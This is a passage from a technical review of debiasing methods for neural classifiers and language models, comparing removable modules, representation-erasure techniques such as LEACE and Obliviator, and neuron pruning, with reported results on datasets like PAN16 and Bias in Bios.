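Zeroing a weight θⱼ is the same as choosing δⱼ = −θⱼ, so ablation can only subtract 0.04 from a weight of 0.04. ModDiffy might subtract 0.01 or add 0.02, whichever lowers the losses, so the weight can keep most of its pre-trained value. But ModDiffy needs labels for both the task and the attribute, and its training has to balance three losses.

Ablation is reversible too, as long as the developer keeps the original weights. Ablation masks are also simpler to combine than difference subnetworks. A weight included in both a gender mask and an age mask is still set to zero when both are applied. But two difference subnetworks that each lower a weight by 0.03 will together lower it by 0.06, and neither was trained to account for the other's change.

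### Removing gender and age from the same tweets

Hauzenberger and colleagues tested such combinations on PAN16, the dataset of roughly 200,000 tweets they also used to compare adversaries with MMD. The task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The table gives their results for BERT-base with adversarial debiasing.

| | Task accuracy | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.5% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
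| Whole model trained against both adversaries | 93.0% | 51.7% | 33.9% |
| Parallel gender module | 93.5% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Parallel age module | 93.5% | 53.8% | 30.1% |
| Both parallel modules added | 93.5% | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| Post-hoc gender module | 93.7% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| Post-hoc age module | 93.7% | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| Both post-hoc modules added | 92.3% | 57.7% | 32.0% |
| Chance | | 50% | 20% |

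Adding the two parallel modules removed most of the leakage without reducing accuracy, and did about as well as training the whole model against both adversaries. But the gender module alone had already lowered age leakage to 32.2%, and the age module alone had lowered gender leakage to 53.8%. This left little leakage for the second module to remove, so the result is a weak test of whether modules combine. The overlap also limits users' ability to choose which attributes to remove, because a user who wants to hide only gender loses most of the age information as well.

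Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the overlap to a correlation between gender and age in the data. That correlation can't fully explain it, because the post-hoc modules were trained on the same tweets and were much more selective. The post-hoc modules are the better test of whether modules can be combined. Each kept nearly all of its effect when the other was added, but task accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

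In BERT-Mini, a model about a tenth the size, the modules clearly interfered with each other. The parallel gender module alone lowered gender leakage from 64.8% to 55.9%, but adding the age module raised it to 60.7%, undoing more than half of the improvement. A small model probably has to use the same weights for more purposes, which makes such interference more likely.

The modules can be tiny. On the PAN16 tweets, the gender module changed 0.01% of BERT-base's weights, or roughly 11,000. The age module changed the full 1% it was allowed, about 1.1 million, so a higher limit might have removed more age information. Most of its changes were near the top of the model, where it altered 7% of the last block. Module size depends on the texts as well as the attribute, since removing gender from a model trained on biographies required changing 0.27% of the weights.

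A plain adapter, with no debiasing, reached only 87.3% on the task in this experiment, 6.2 points below fine-tuning. The gap may be due more to the training than to adapters themselves. Kumar and colleagues' plain adapter reached 92.3% on the same task and model, slightly above their fine-tuned baseline. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' results, an adapter trained on the task and both debiasing losses reached 92.2%, which would be surprising if adapters were too small for the task.

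### A dial instead of a switch

ConGater, from Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, lets the user set the strength of debiasing while the model is running. (Sheng and colleagues later used it as a baseline for Dual Filter.) After each block, a small network shaped like an adapter computes a value v for every entry of the vector h. ConGater then multiplies the entry by a gate:

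gate = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eᵛ).

The user chooses ω between 0 and 1. At ω = 0 every gate is 1 and the model is unchanged. At ω = 1 the formula becomes an ordinary sigmoid. An entry with v = −2 keeps 100% of its size at ω = 0, 48% at ω = 0.5 and 12% at ω = 1, while an entry with v = 4 keeps at least 98% at every ω.

During training, the model learns the task at ω = 0, and the gates learn from the task and debiasing losses at ω = 1. Although training uses no values in between, Masoudian and colleagues found that leakage fell steadily as they raised ω from 0 to 1. On PAN16 with BERT-base, age leakage with the gates fully closed was 21.3%, almost chance, compared with 42.3% after plain fine-tuning. Task accuracy was 93.8% with the gates closed and 93.6% after plain fine-tuning.

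ConGater's adjustable debiasing strength, ω, is more useful where debiasing substantially reduces task performance. Masoudian and colleagues also debiased a search model, measuring how high it ranked the first relevant result (higher is better) and how gender-neutral the wording of its results was. Without debiasing, the model scored 0.234 for ranking and 0.904 for neutrality. Fine-tuning the whole model with a strong neutrality loss gave 0.079 and 0.972. ConGater gave 0.168 and 0.970 at full strength, and 0.227 and 0.917 at ω = 0.4 with no further training.

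A gate can shrink an entry but never change its sign, so an entry that encodes gender as ±1 would become ±0.12 at the setting above, and a good enough probe could still recover gender from it. The gates for different attributes also affect each other. In a version with separate dials for gender and age, both kinds of leakage were lowest at settings such as 1 for age and 0.1 for gender, so turning both dials all the way up was not the best choice.

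Reducing leakage did not reliably narrow the gap in true positive rates either, although Masoudian and colleagues found that the gap shrank slightly on biographies and hate speech.

### Fusing separate adapters

Kumar and colleagues deal with interference by training an extra layer to combine the modules. Their method, DAM, has three stages and keeps the pre-trained model frozen throughout.

1. Train a task adapter on the task alone.
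2. Train one debiasing adapter per attribute on its adversarial loss alone.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer on the task and debiasing losses together.

The fusion layer is a form of attention in which the block's vector supplies the query and the adapters' outputs supply the keys and values. It returns a weighted sum of those outputs. The second stage has no task loss, so a debiasing adapter may discard information useful for the task, which the fusion layer then has to recover from the task adapter.

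On PAN16, DAM with both debiasing adapters scored 92.4% on the task, while probes scored 51.6% for gender and 22.0% for age. With plain fine-tuning in the same study, the task score was 92.2%, and probes scored 71.1% for gender and 42.3% for age. Training the whole model against both adversaries removed gender equally well but left the age probe at 27.4%. The age figures aren't comparable with ModDiffy's because the two studies start from quite different baselines on the same data.

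Fusion makes modules less convenient. The fusion layer learns to combine a particular set of adapters, so each combination of attributes seems to need its own fusion layer. DAM also trains 24.8 million parameters on BERT-base, over 20 times as many as the largest ModDiffy module stores.

### Modules learned before fine-tuning

All of these modules need attribute labels for the task's own texts or similar ones. In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) instead train the module before the task, on text in which they have swapped words such as "he" and "she". They then freeze the module, insert it, and fine-tune the rest of the model on the task. They hope the frozen module will preserve the debiasing while the rest of the model changes.

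They tried four kinds of module on BERT and measured the gap in true positive rates between men and women when predicting occupations. Prompt tuning, which learns a few extra vectors placed before the text, lowered the gap from 13.05 to 11.98 and accuracy from 81.3% to 81.1%. A sparse set of weight changes, similar to ModDiffy's, lowered the gap to 12.04. An adapter and a low-rank adapter raised it slightly, to 13.22 and 13.67. The effects are small, and the swapping only covers explicitly gendered words. The module also can't be removed in the same sense, because the rest of the model learned the task with the module in place and might not work properly without it.

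### Low-rank adapters and task vectors

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has become a common way to fine-tune larger models. It learns a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices,

W = W₀ + AB,

where A has size d × r, B has size r × k, and r is very small. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 4, this takes 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Like a difference subnetwork, the change can merge into the weights or come off again.

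In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) use these adapters in a setting where one party has the task labels and another has the gender labels. The two parties exchange only adapters, not data or classification heads. They tested three methods on photographs of faces, using an 86-million-parameter vision transformer.

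The simplest method was to train an adapter to predict gender, subtract it from the model, and then train a task adapter, but this had no clear benefit. A likely reason is that the pre-trained vectors already contain gender information, so subtracting what the model learned about reading it leaves that information available to the task adapter. Adversarial training gave mixed results. In recognising baldness, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.433 to 0.025, but precision fell from 0.58 to 0.30.

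The third method trains the task adapter with a penalty meant to keep it orthogonal to the gender adapter. It reduced the baldness gap to 0.017 and raised precision slightly. However, the unmodified classifier labelled only a handful of women as bald in a test set of about 30,000 images, so the gap depends on very few cases. On classifying age in a second collection, the penalty barely changed the gap (0.076 against 0.070). The formula is also puzzling because it penalises the distance between AᵀA′ and the identity matrix, where A and A′ belong to the two adapters, and this would encourage overlap between them. If that is not a misprint, something other than orthogonality explains the improvement.

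A task vector is the full set of changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters, Δθ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. Developers can add it to a model or subtract it, and can first scale it by a number λ. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists reducing social bias among the uses of subtraction.

In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) tested adding task vectors to models as large as LLaMA-2 7B. They fine-tuned a separate hate-speech classifier on texts about each demographic group, such as women or trans men, and added all the resulting vectors to the base model, scaled by a single coefficient λ. For gender groups, values of λ above about 0.3 kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, while differences between groups in prediction and error rates were typically smaller. The results were fairer than with ordinary fine-tuning for five of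 seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups.

They also added one group's vector at a time to a model already fine-tuned on all groups. The vector for men narrowed the average gaps steadily as λ rose. The vector for women raised accuracy on texts about trans women but tended to make the results less fair for men, and the one for Native Americans widened the gaps without changing accuracy. Some groups had very little data (153 texts for Native Americans), so noise may account for part of these results. Still, the pattern is the same interference that affected ModDiffy's modules, in a much larger model.

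Neither of these studies trains a probe, so they can't show whether the modules hide the attribute or only even out the decisions. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) debiases with projections and uses a low-rank adapter only to recover the lost accuracy. The projections remove each sensitive attribute from the model's representation of a prompt, and a learned gate sets the strength of each projection. A second gate controls the adapter.

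Pérez-Peralta and colleagues recently tested the older designs in what they call a proof of concept. They fine-tuned BERT on nine general language tasks and measured how strongly it associated men with mathematics and women with the arts. The average association fell from 0.244 to 0.121 with adapters and 0.092 with a difference subnetwork. Much of that fall comes from positive and negative scores cancelling out in the average. The average absolute scores are 0.223 with adapters and 0.210 with the difference subnetwork, so the associations were often reversed instead of removed. Average task performance fell by less than a point with either method, but the difference subnetwork lost 27 points on one task, judging how similar two sentences are.

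### Control of the switch

Removable modules leave the original model intact, so it still has its bias. Masoudian and colleagues warn that their method could be misused in areas such as job recommendation, because the same model can make biased or debiased decisions. A developer who wants a permanent fix can merge a difference subnetwork or low-rank adapter into the weights and delete the original, but then loses the main advantage of modules, which is that they can be removed.

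Someone also has to decide which modules to apply to each input. In the PAN16 experiments, every tweet in a given test went through the same modules, and no method of choosing between them was tested. A search engine, for example, would need a reliable way to recognise a question about pregnancy before turning gender information back on.

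## The case for editing the model's internal vectors

A developer can edit the vectors a transformer produces without changing its weights. If the classification head receives vectors without a gender signal, it can't use gender, whatever the blocks below have learned. The edit is often a single matrix, which the developer computes from stored vectors and their gender labels. The encoder needs no retraining, so this also works on vectors from a commercial model whose weights are private. Some of these methods come with a proof of what a classifier can't recover afterwards, which the weight masks described earlier lack.

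### Projecting out a direction

Suppose the final vector of a dementia classifier has two numbers, and the data contain four kinds of speaker in equal numbers.

| Speaker | Original vector | After plain projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with dementia | (0.8, 1.6) | (−0.48, 0.64) | (0, 1) |
| Healthy woman | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.48, −0.64) | (0, −1) |
| Man with dementia | (−0.8, 0.4) | (−0.48, 0.64) | (0, 1) |
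| Healthy man | (−0.8, −1.6) | (0.48, −0.64) | (0, −1) |

Plain projection takes three steps.

1. Average the vectors of each group. This gives (0.8, 0.6) for women and (−0.8, −0.6) for men.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u = (0.8, 0.6).
3. Remove from every vector its component along u: Px = x − (u·x)u, where P = I − uuᵀ.

For a woman with dementia, u·x is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.6, and subtracting 1.6u from her vector leaves (−0.48, 0.64).

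Before the projection, a linear classifier could identify gender from the vector's first number alone. Afterwards, women and men have the same average vector, so any linear score a·x + c has the same average in both groups. A linear classifier trained to predict gender can then do no better than one that ignores the vector. A linear classifier trained to detect dementia can still do so, because the projection leaves people with and without dementia at different points.

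In this example, the projection removes gender completely, so a woman and a man with the same diagnosis end up with identical vectors. With real vectors, it only makes the groups' average vectors equal.

### From repeated projection to a closed form

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the model's internal vectors, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than chance.

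INLP can remove more than necessary. In the example, the classifier with the widest margin between women and men uses only the first number. Removing that direction leaves the second number, which still averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. INLP therefore needs another round, which removes the second number too and leaves nothing of the two-dimensional vector.

R-LACE looks for the best projection directly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor and a linear transformation of limited rank. In symbols,

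max over P, min over θ of: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ·Pxᵢ, zᵢ),

where ℓ is the predictor's loss and zᵢ is the attribute. Training adjusts θ to predict gender as well as possible and adjusts P, which may remove only a fixed number of dimensions, to make that prediction fail. The set-up resembles adversarial training, but the encoder stays frozen.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this search with a formula that guarantees the edited vector **linearly guards** the sensitive attribute. A vector x linearly guards an attribute z if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor b + Ax has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include cross-entropy, which most classifiers use in training.

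The paper proves that x linearly guards z exactly when every group has the same average vector, or equivalently when no entry of x has any covariance with z. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing each person's vector with their group's average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If all groups share one average, the predictor gives everyone the same output after this replacement, so the original predictor can't do better than the best constant prediction.

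Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − M⁻¹QM(x − E[x]).

The whitening matrix M rescales the vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q projects onto the direction M·Cov(x, z). For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes a single direction.

In the example, plain projection shrinks the distance between people with and without dementia from 2 to 1.6, because u overlaps with the direction that encodes dementia. LEACE accounts for correlations between entries and keeps the distance at 2. It also moves the vectors less, by a mean squared distance of 1, compared with 1.36 for projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are identical when the vectors have zero mean, uncorrelated entries and unit variance.

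The *LEACE* paper compares LEACE, R-LACE and INLP on the final vectors of a frozen BERT, using biographies labeled with gender and profession. Only LEACE brought a linear gender probe down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took roughly a hundred times as long, and INLP fell well short. The gap between LEACE and INLP was larger for each word's part of speech, an attribute with 18 values. After twenty rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions from BERT's vectors and a classifier could still beat the baseline, whereas LEACE removed 17.

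Editing the vectors with LEACE reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The gap can therefore remain large even when a linear probe predicts gender no better than chance.

LEACE can also edit every layer of a network. It fits a projection at the lowest layer, passes the edited vectors to the next layer and fits a new projection there, since each edit changes what later layers receive. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised the model's loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 0.69. This control, of a kind the Dual Filter experiments lack, shows that the choice of directions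 mattered.

### A projection is also a weight change

Suppose a linear map with weights W and bias c receives the vector x. Inserting a projection before it gives

W(Px) + c = (WP)x + c.

Replacing W with WP therefore has the same effect on the output as projecting the vector x with P. LEACE also adds a constant b = (I − P)E[x], which goes into the bias: W(Px + b) + c = (WP)x + (Wb + c).

For a plain projection, the change in the weights is

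WP − W = −(Wu)uᵀ.

The weight that connects entry j to output i changes by −(Wu)ᵢuⱼ. If u has no zero entries, every weight feeding an output that responds to the gender direction changes. With BERT-base and two labels, all 1,536 weights in the head could change, although 770 numbers (768 for u and two for Wu) can describe the change.

Suppose the head in the example uses only the second number, so W = (0, 1). It gives a woman with dementia a score of 1.6 and a man with dementia 0.4. The projected weights are

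WP = (0, 1) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64),

and both people now score 0.64. The correction depends on giving the first number a negative weight where the head previously had a zero. Ablation can't do this. The only weight it could remove is the 1, which would also stop the head from detecting dementia.

Zeroing a whole column of W is a special case of projection, in which u points along one entry of the vector. The original Confounder Filter can therefore do the same thing as a projection if gender occupies an entry of its own. If gender is spread over hundreds of entries, a projection can cancel the combined signal while keeping most of what each entry contributes to the task.

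Folding P into the head gives the same output as applying P to the final vectors, but it leaves the vectors themselves unedited, so a probe or another team's head can still recover gender from them. A developer who wants to share the vectors has to edit them directly or change the layer that produces them. If that layer is a linear map V, they can replace it with PV. Making the edit through the weights is harder in the middle of a transformer, because many layers add to the running vector and many later matrices use it, with nonlinear normalisation steps in between.

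### When the attribute and the label are correlated

The example so far has equal dementia rates in women and men. At α = 3, the average vector is (0.8, 1.1) for women and (−0.8, −1.1) for men. The difference now includes some of the dementia signal, because more of the women have dementia. LEACE would reduce every vector to its second number:

| Speaker | Share of the data | Second number after LEACE |
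|---|---|---|
| Woman with dementia | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| Healthy woman | 12.5% | −1.5 |
| Man with dementia | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Healthy man | 37.5% | −0.5 |

Women and men both average zero, so the guarantee holds. But among people with the same diagnosis, women now score one point lower than men. The distance between the two largest groups, women with dementia and healthy men, has fallen from 2 to 1, so if the vectors are noisy, these groups are now easier to confuse.

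*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the label and the attribute are associated. Vectors that keep a linear signal for the task can't hide the attribute from linear classifiers both across the whole population and within each label. For example, if dementia is more common among women, a useful dementia score should be higher for women on average. Making the overall averages equal therefore forces scores to differ between women and men with the same diagnosis. Equal averages are the wrong target for robustness, which requires that predictions not depend on gender once the diagnosis is known.

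This probably contributed to the gap of 0.158 in the biographies, where many professions are strongly associated with one gender.

TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, measures how the vectors covary with the attribute within each task label and removes the directions in which they do. In the α = 3 example, it would place everyone with dementia at (0.4, 1.3) and everyone healthy at (−0.4, −1.3), regardless of gender. Fitting it requires both task and attribute labels, but applying it to new vectors requires neither.

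They tested both versions on vectors from 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which treats the condition. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
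| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, while avoiding about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss in performance. Some of LEACE's extra loss came from removing information about the tube that the diagnosis itself reveals. The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the attribute being hidden and the one being predicted. It made little difference in photographs of faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related.

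### Why nonlinear probes recover the attribute

Two groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose half the women have the vector (1, 1) and half (−1, −1), while half the men have (1, −1) and half (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A small neural network can learn that rule and identify everyone's gender.

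A straight line can classify three of the four points correctly, giving 75% accuracy. The guarantee still holds because it concerns loss rather than accuracy. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on these data would give both numbers a weight of zero.

The weakness is large in practice. He et al. applied LEACE to vectors from four image encoders, for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. On the data used to fit the edit, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new photographs, the average AUC was 0.54 to 0.55 for linear probes and 0.86 to 0.90 for small neural networks, depending on the encoder. As with adversarial training, a new classifier can recover information that another classifier could not detect.

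If a developer only wants to stop a linear head from using gender, the linear guarantee covers that head, apart from the error in applying the edit to new data. The guarantee covers much less when the edit is made in the middle of a transformer, because the later blocks are nonlinear and could recover gender from the information that remains.

### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to remove every statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n people as

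HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH).

K holds the similarity between each pair of people's vectors, L holds the similarity between their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when people with similar vectors tend to have the same gender. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel in MMD, its true value is zero only if the vectors and gender are independent, in which case no probe of any kind could predict gender from the vectors better than chance.

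Earlier nonlinear methods applied a kernel to the vectors and then linearly erased the attribute from the result. As Akbari and colleagues point out, this protects only against linear classifiers that use the same kernel features. Another nonlinear classifier can still detect the attribute in the vectors. Obliviator instead trains a small neural network to produce new vectors, in rounds of two steps each.

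1. The network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute. Its loss also rewards a high HSIC with the original vectors and with the vectors from the previous round, so that other information survives. If task labels are available, the loss includes them too.
2. An eigenvalue problem finds functions of the new vectors that preserve this useful information and have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

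When Akbari and colleagues trained a network in a single step, the accuracy of gender prediction fell at first but then levelled off and fluctuated above chance. Obliviator's repeated steps brought it close to chance. With a fine-tuned BERT on biographies, the best competing method still left gender accuracy 14 points above chance.

Their probing results also show how easily a test can miss leakage. After one single-step edit, neural-network probes did no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, was about 80% accurate. The neural networks reached similar accuracy once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information was still there after the edit. For their main results, they therefore train three neural networks and seven support vector machines and report the highest accuracy.

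Erasure also made decisions fairer. With a frozen BERT, the true-positive-rate gap on biographies fell from 0.157 to 0.046.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep HSIC for removing the attribute but use a different way to preserve everything else. An encoder e compresses the vector x to a code of 512 numbers. A decoder d then has to rebuild x from the code and the person's true attribute z. The loss is

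L = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ), zᵢ)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The decoder receives gender separately, so the code can omit gender but must keep everything else that helps to rebuild the vector. The second term penalises any dependence between the code and gender. After training, the classifier uses e(x), which can be computed without the decoder or the person's gender.

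Their theorem assumes that every vector has the form x = f(u, z), where u stands for everything except the attribute. It also assumes that different pairs (u, z) always give different vectors, and that u is independent of z. If reconstruction is perfect and e(x) is independent of z, then

I(x; e(x)) = H(x | z) = H(u),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of how much information a variable contains. The code then holds all the information in u and none about the attribute. No other function of x that is independent of z can hold more.

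The proof starts from the fact that, for any code independent of z,

I(x; e(x)) = H(x | z) − H(x | e(x), z).

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains once the code and the attribute are known. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, which maximizes the mutual information. Simai and colleagues state this result for discrete variables, and it describes an ideal solution that training may not find.

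The comparison with Obliviator used frozen encoders and Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies from 28 professions. The table shows profession accuracy at roughly equal gender leakage. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Encoder | Gender probe | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% (61% with profession labels) |
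| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, probes on BERT's vectors predicted gender with at least 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.5%. The autoencoder therefore removed nearly all the gender signal while lowering profession accuracy by about 6 points, without using profession labels. On LLaMA, the 63% accuracy for gender is still well above chance, so those results are less impressive than they look.

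Simai and colleagues ran each setting five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Other kinds of probe gave similar results on BERT, predicting gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. A direct statistical test on two sets of tweets found some remaining dependence on dialect. The test never detected it with samples of 1,000 tweets, but did in 23 of 40 trials with samples of 5,000.

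The assumption that u is independent of the attribute is a serious limitation here. In the dementia data at α = 3, the diagnosis is part of u and is correlated with gender, so no code can keep all the information about the diagnosis and stay independent of gender. Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened such a correlation in a simulation. The probe stayed near chance throughout, but the code lost more and more of the one useful quantity correlated with the attribute, while keeping the unrelated quantities almost intact.

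Akbari and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy with Obliviator on real tweets. They predicted sentiment and erased dialect information until a probe's accuracy at detecting dialect fell to 55%. When dialect was unrelated to sentiment, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Han and colleagues' adversaries improved accuracy under the same degree of skew but hardly reduced leakage.

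A developer could reduce the problem by fitting either method on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced, if enough such data exist.

### Regressing out the confounder inside a transformer

Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, put the edit inside the network as a layer called R-MDN. For each feature h in an internal vector, the layer fits a linear regression on the confounder s and the label y,

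h = β_s s + β_y y + r,

and passes on h − β_s s. Including the label prevents the regression from treating an effect of dementia as an effect of gender. In the α = 3 example, with s = +1 for women and −1 for men, β_s would be (0.8, 0.6). The layer would leave (0, 1) for everyone with dementia and (0, −1) for everyone healthy.

Editing vectors without using the diagnosis label can make an attribute easier to detect. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues tested an existing method that regresses the vectors on the attribute alone, here the presence of a tube, and removes the fitted part. Among images with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear probe's AUC for detecting the tube was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than with unedited vectors.

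An earlier version of R-MDN computed its coefficients from whole batches of examples, which doesn't suit vision transformers because they process the examples in a batch independently. R-MDN uses recursive least squares to update its estimates as each example or small batch arrives, so the coefficients can also adjust when a confounder's influence changes over time. The layer can go at several depths, so the network can remove effects that a single linear regression would miss.

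Shah and colleagues gradually removed the confounder from synthetic test examples. The R-MDN network's accuracy stayed steady, which suggests that the network wasn't relying on the confounder. However, the subtraction uses each person's value of s, so a clinic would need to record a patient's gender to apply the formula, whereas a LEACE projection can be applied without it.

### Race and gender directions in hiring models

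Language models that screen job applicants usually have no separate classification head, but their internal vectors can still contain directions for race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models that appear fair in simple hiring tests again show race and gender biases of up to 12% when the tests include realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to be highly selective.

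The paper's remedy is to edit the model's vectors along the race and gender directions. Each direction is the difference between the model's average vectors for inputs from two groups, as in the two-number example. The paper reports that this edit also improves fairness in the realistic settings. It may hold up better than an instruction to ignore race, because its effect doesn't depend on how strongly that instruction influences the model relative to the rest of a long prompt. But the guarantee for linear classifiers doesn't extend to the many nonlinear layers that follow the edit, so the edit has to be judged by the model's hiring decisions.

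Such an edit also covers only the attributes that the developer thought to include. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested 29 language models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. Alignment training had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and the representations of race and gender towards higher odds. Removing only the race and gender directions could leave the penalty for disabled candidates in place.

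## Whether the attribute has parameters of its own

Unlike projection, zeroing a parameter removes everything the parameter does. Ablation is therefore precise only if the attribute and the task depend mostly on different parameters.

### What ablation assumes

For a dementia classifier, the argument for ablation has five premises.

1. The gender information that affects the classifier's decisions passes through a limited set of parameters.
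2. The developer's score finds that set.
3. The parameters in the set contribute little to detecting dementia.
4. After the developer zeroes them, the remaining parameters don't supply the same gender information.
5. Together, the chosen parameters widen the gap between women and men, so removing them narrows it.

If the chosen parameters also help detect dementia, zeroing them makes the classifier worse at its task. If other parameters hold copies of the gender signal, the gap remains. And if some of the chosen parameters were keeping the gap small, zeroing them can widen it. Boglioni and colleagues' planted facts already gave reason to doubt that a developer can find the right set. Most of the evidence on the other premises comes from models that were not fine-tuned for classification.

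### Weights that change in both trainings

Sheng and colleagues looked for shared weights in their two copies of BERT-base, one fine-tuned for dementia and the other for gender. In each copy they marked the 15% of weights that had changed most. They then compared the marked positions, matrix by matrix, using the Jaccard index:

J(U, V) = |U ∩ V| / |U ∪ V|.

In a matrix of 100 weights, each list has 15 positions. If the lists share six positions, they cover 24 in total, so J = 6/24 = 0.25. J ranges from 0 for lists with no shared positions to 1 for identical lists. Two random lists would share 2.25 positions on average, giving a J of about 0.08.

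In the lower blocks, the dementia and gender lists were most alike in the attention layers, especially in the value and output matrices (W_V and W_O), which determine what information attention passes on. In the higher blocks, the lists became more alike in the feed-forward matrices, with a jump in block 12, the last. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the model stores information throughout the network and shifts the storage from layer to layer. Dementia detection also suffered when they zeroed weights to reduce ΔFPR, which they take as a sign of entanglement.

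The overlap may have little to do with gender, however. The pattern was similar at every α Sheng and colleagues tried, including α = 1, where gender does not help predict dementia. If the shortcut caused the overlap, the overlap should be weaker there. Some weights may change a lot in any classification training. Block 12, for example, is directly below the new classification head, so it may receive strong gradients whatever the labels are. Fine-tuning a third copy of BERT on an arbitrary label, such as whether a transcript's file number is odd or even, would show how much overlap to expect from fine-tuning alone. Sheng and colleagues report neither this comparison nor a chance level for the index.

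Zeroing 10% of the network with Dual Filter's intersection mask lowered AUPRC by only 0.03, so a shared change in parameters does not prove that they serve the same function.

### Zeroing up to 40 neurons

Removing parts of a network is a more direct test of what they do. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) removed neurons that respond to a person's religion, age, race or gender. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, which has strong training in Spanish. All three models are general text generators, and the researchers did not fine-tune them for any task.

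Neurons in these models are gated, which means that each one multiplies two numbers computed from the token's vector x:

a = SiLU(x·g) × (x·v).

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and g and v are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by the value a and adds the result to the running vector. The method has four steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute. In one pair, for instance, either a Christian or a Muslim applies for a job, and the model has to complete what the interviewer thought. The English set has 70 pairs, and both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens.
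2. Run the model on both prompts and average each neuron's activation a over the tokens of each prompt.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average it over all pairs P for that attribute: BiasScore(i) = (1/|P|) Σ_p | ā_i(p₁) − ā_i(p₂) |.
4. Set all the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, from 1 to 40 neurons at a time.

Martra and colleagues also define a version of the score that spares neurons with a wide range of weights, but considered it unnecessary for so few neurons.

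The average score was highest in the final layer for every model, language and attribute. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias is concentrated there. However, the score isn't scaled by a neuron's usual activation, so a layer with larger activations would rank highly even if it weren't specific to these attributes.

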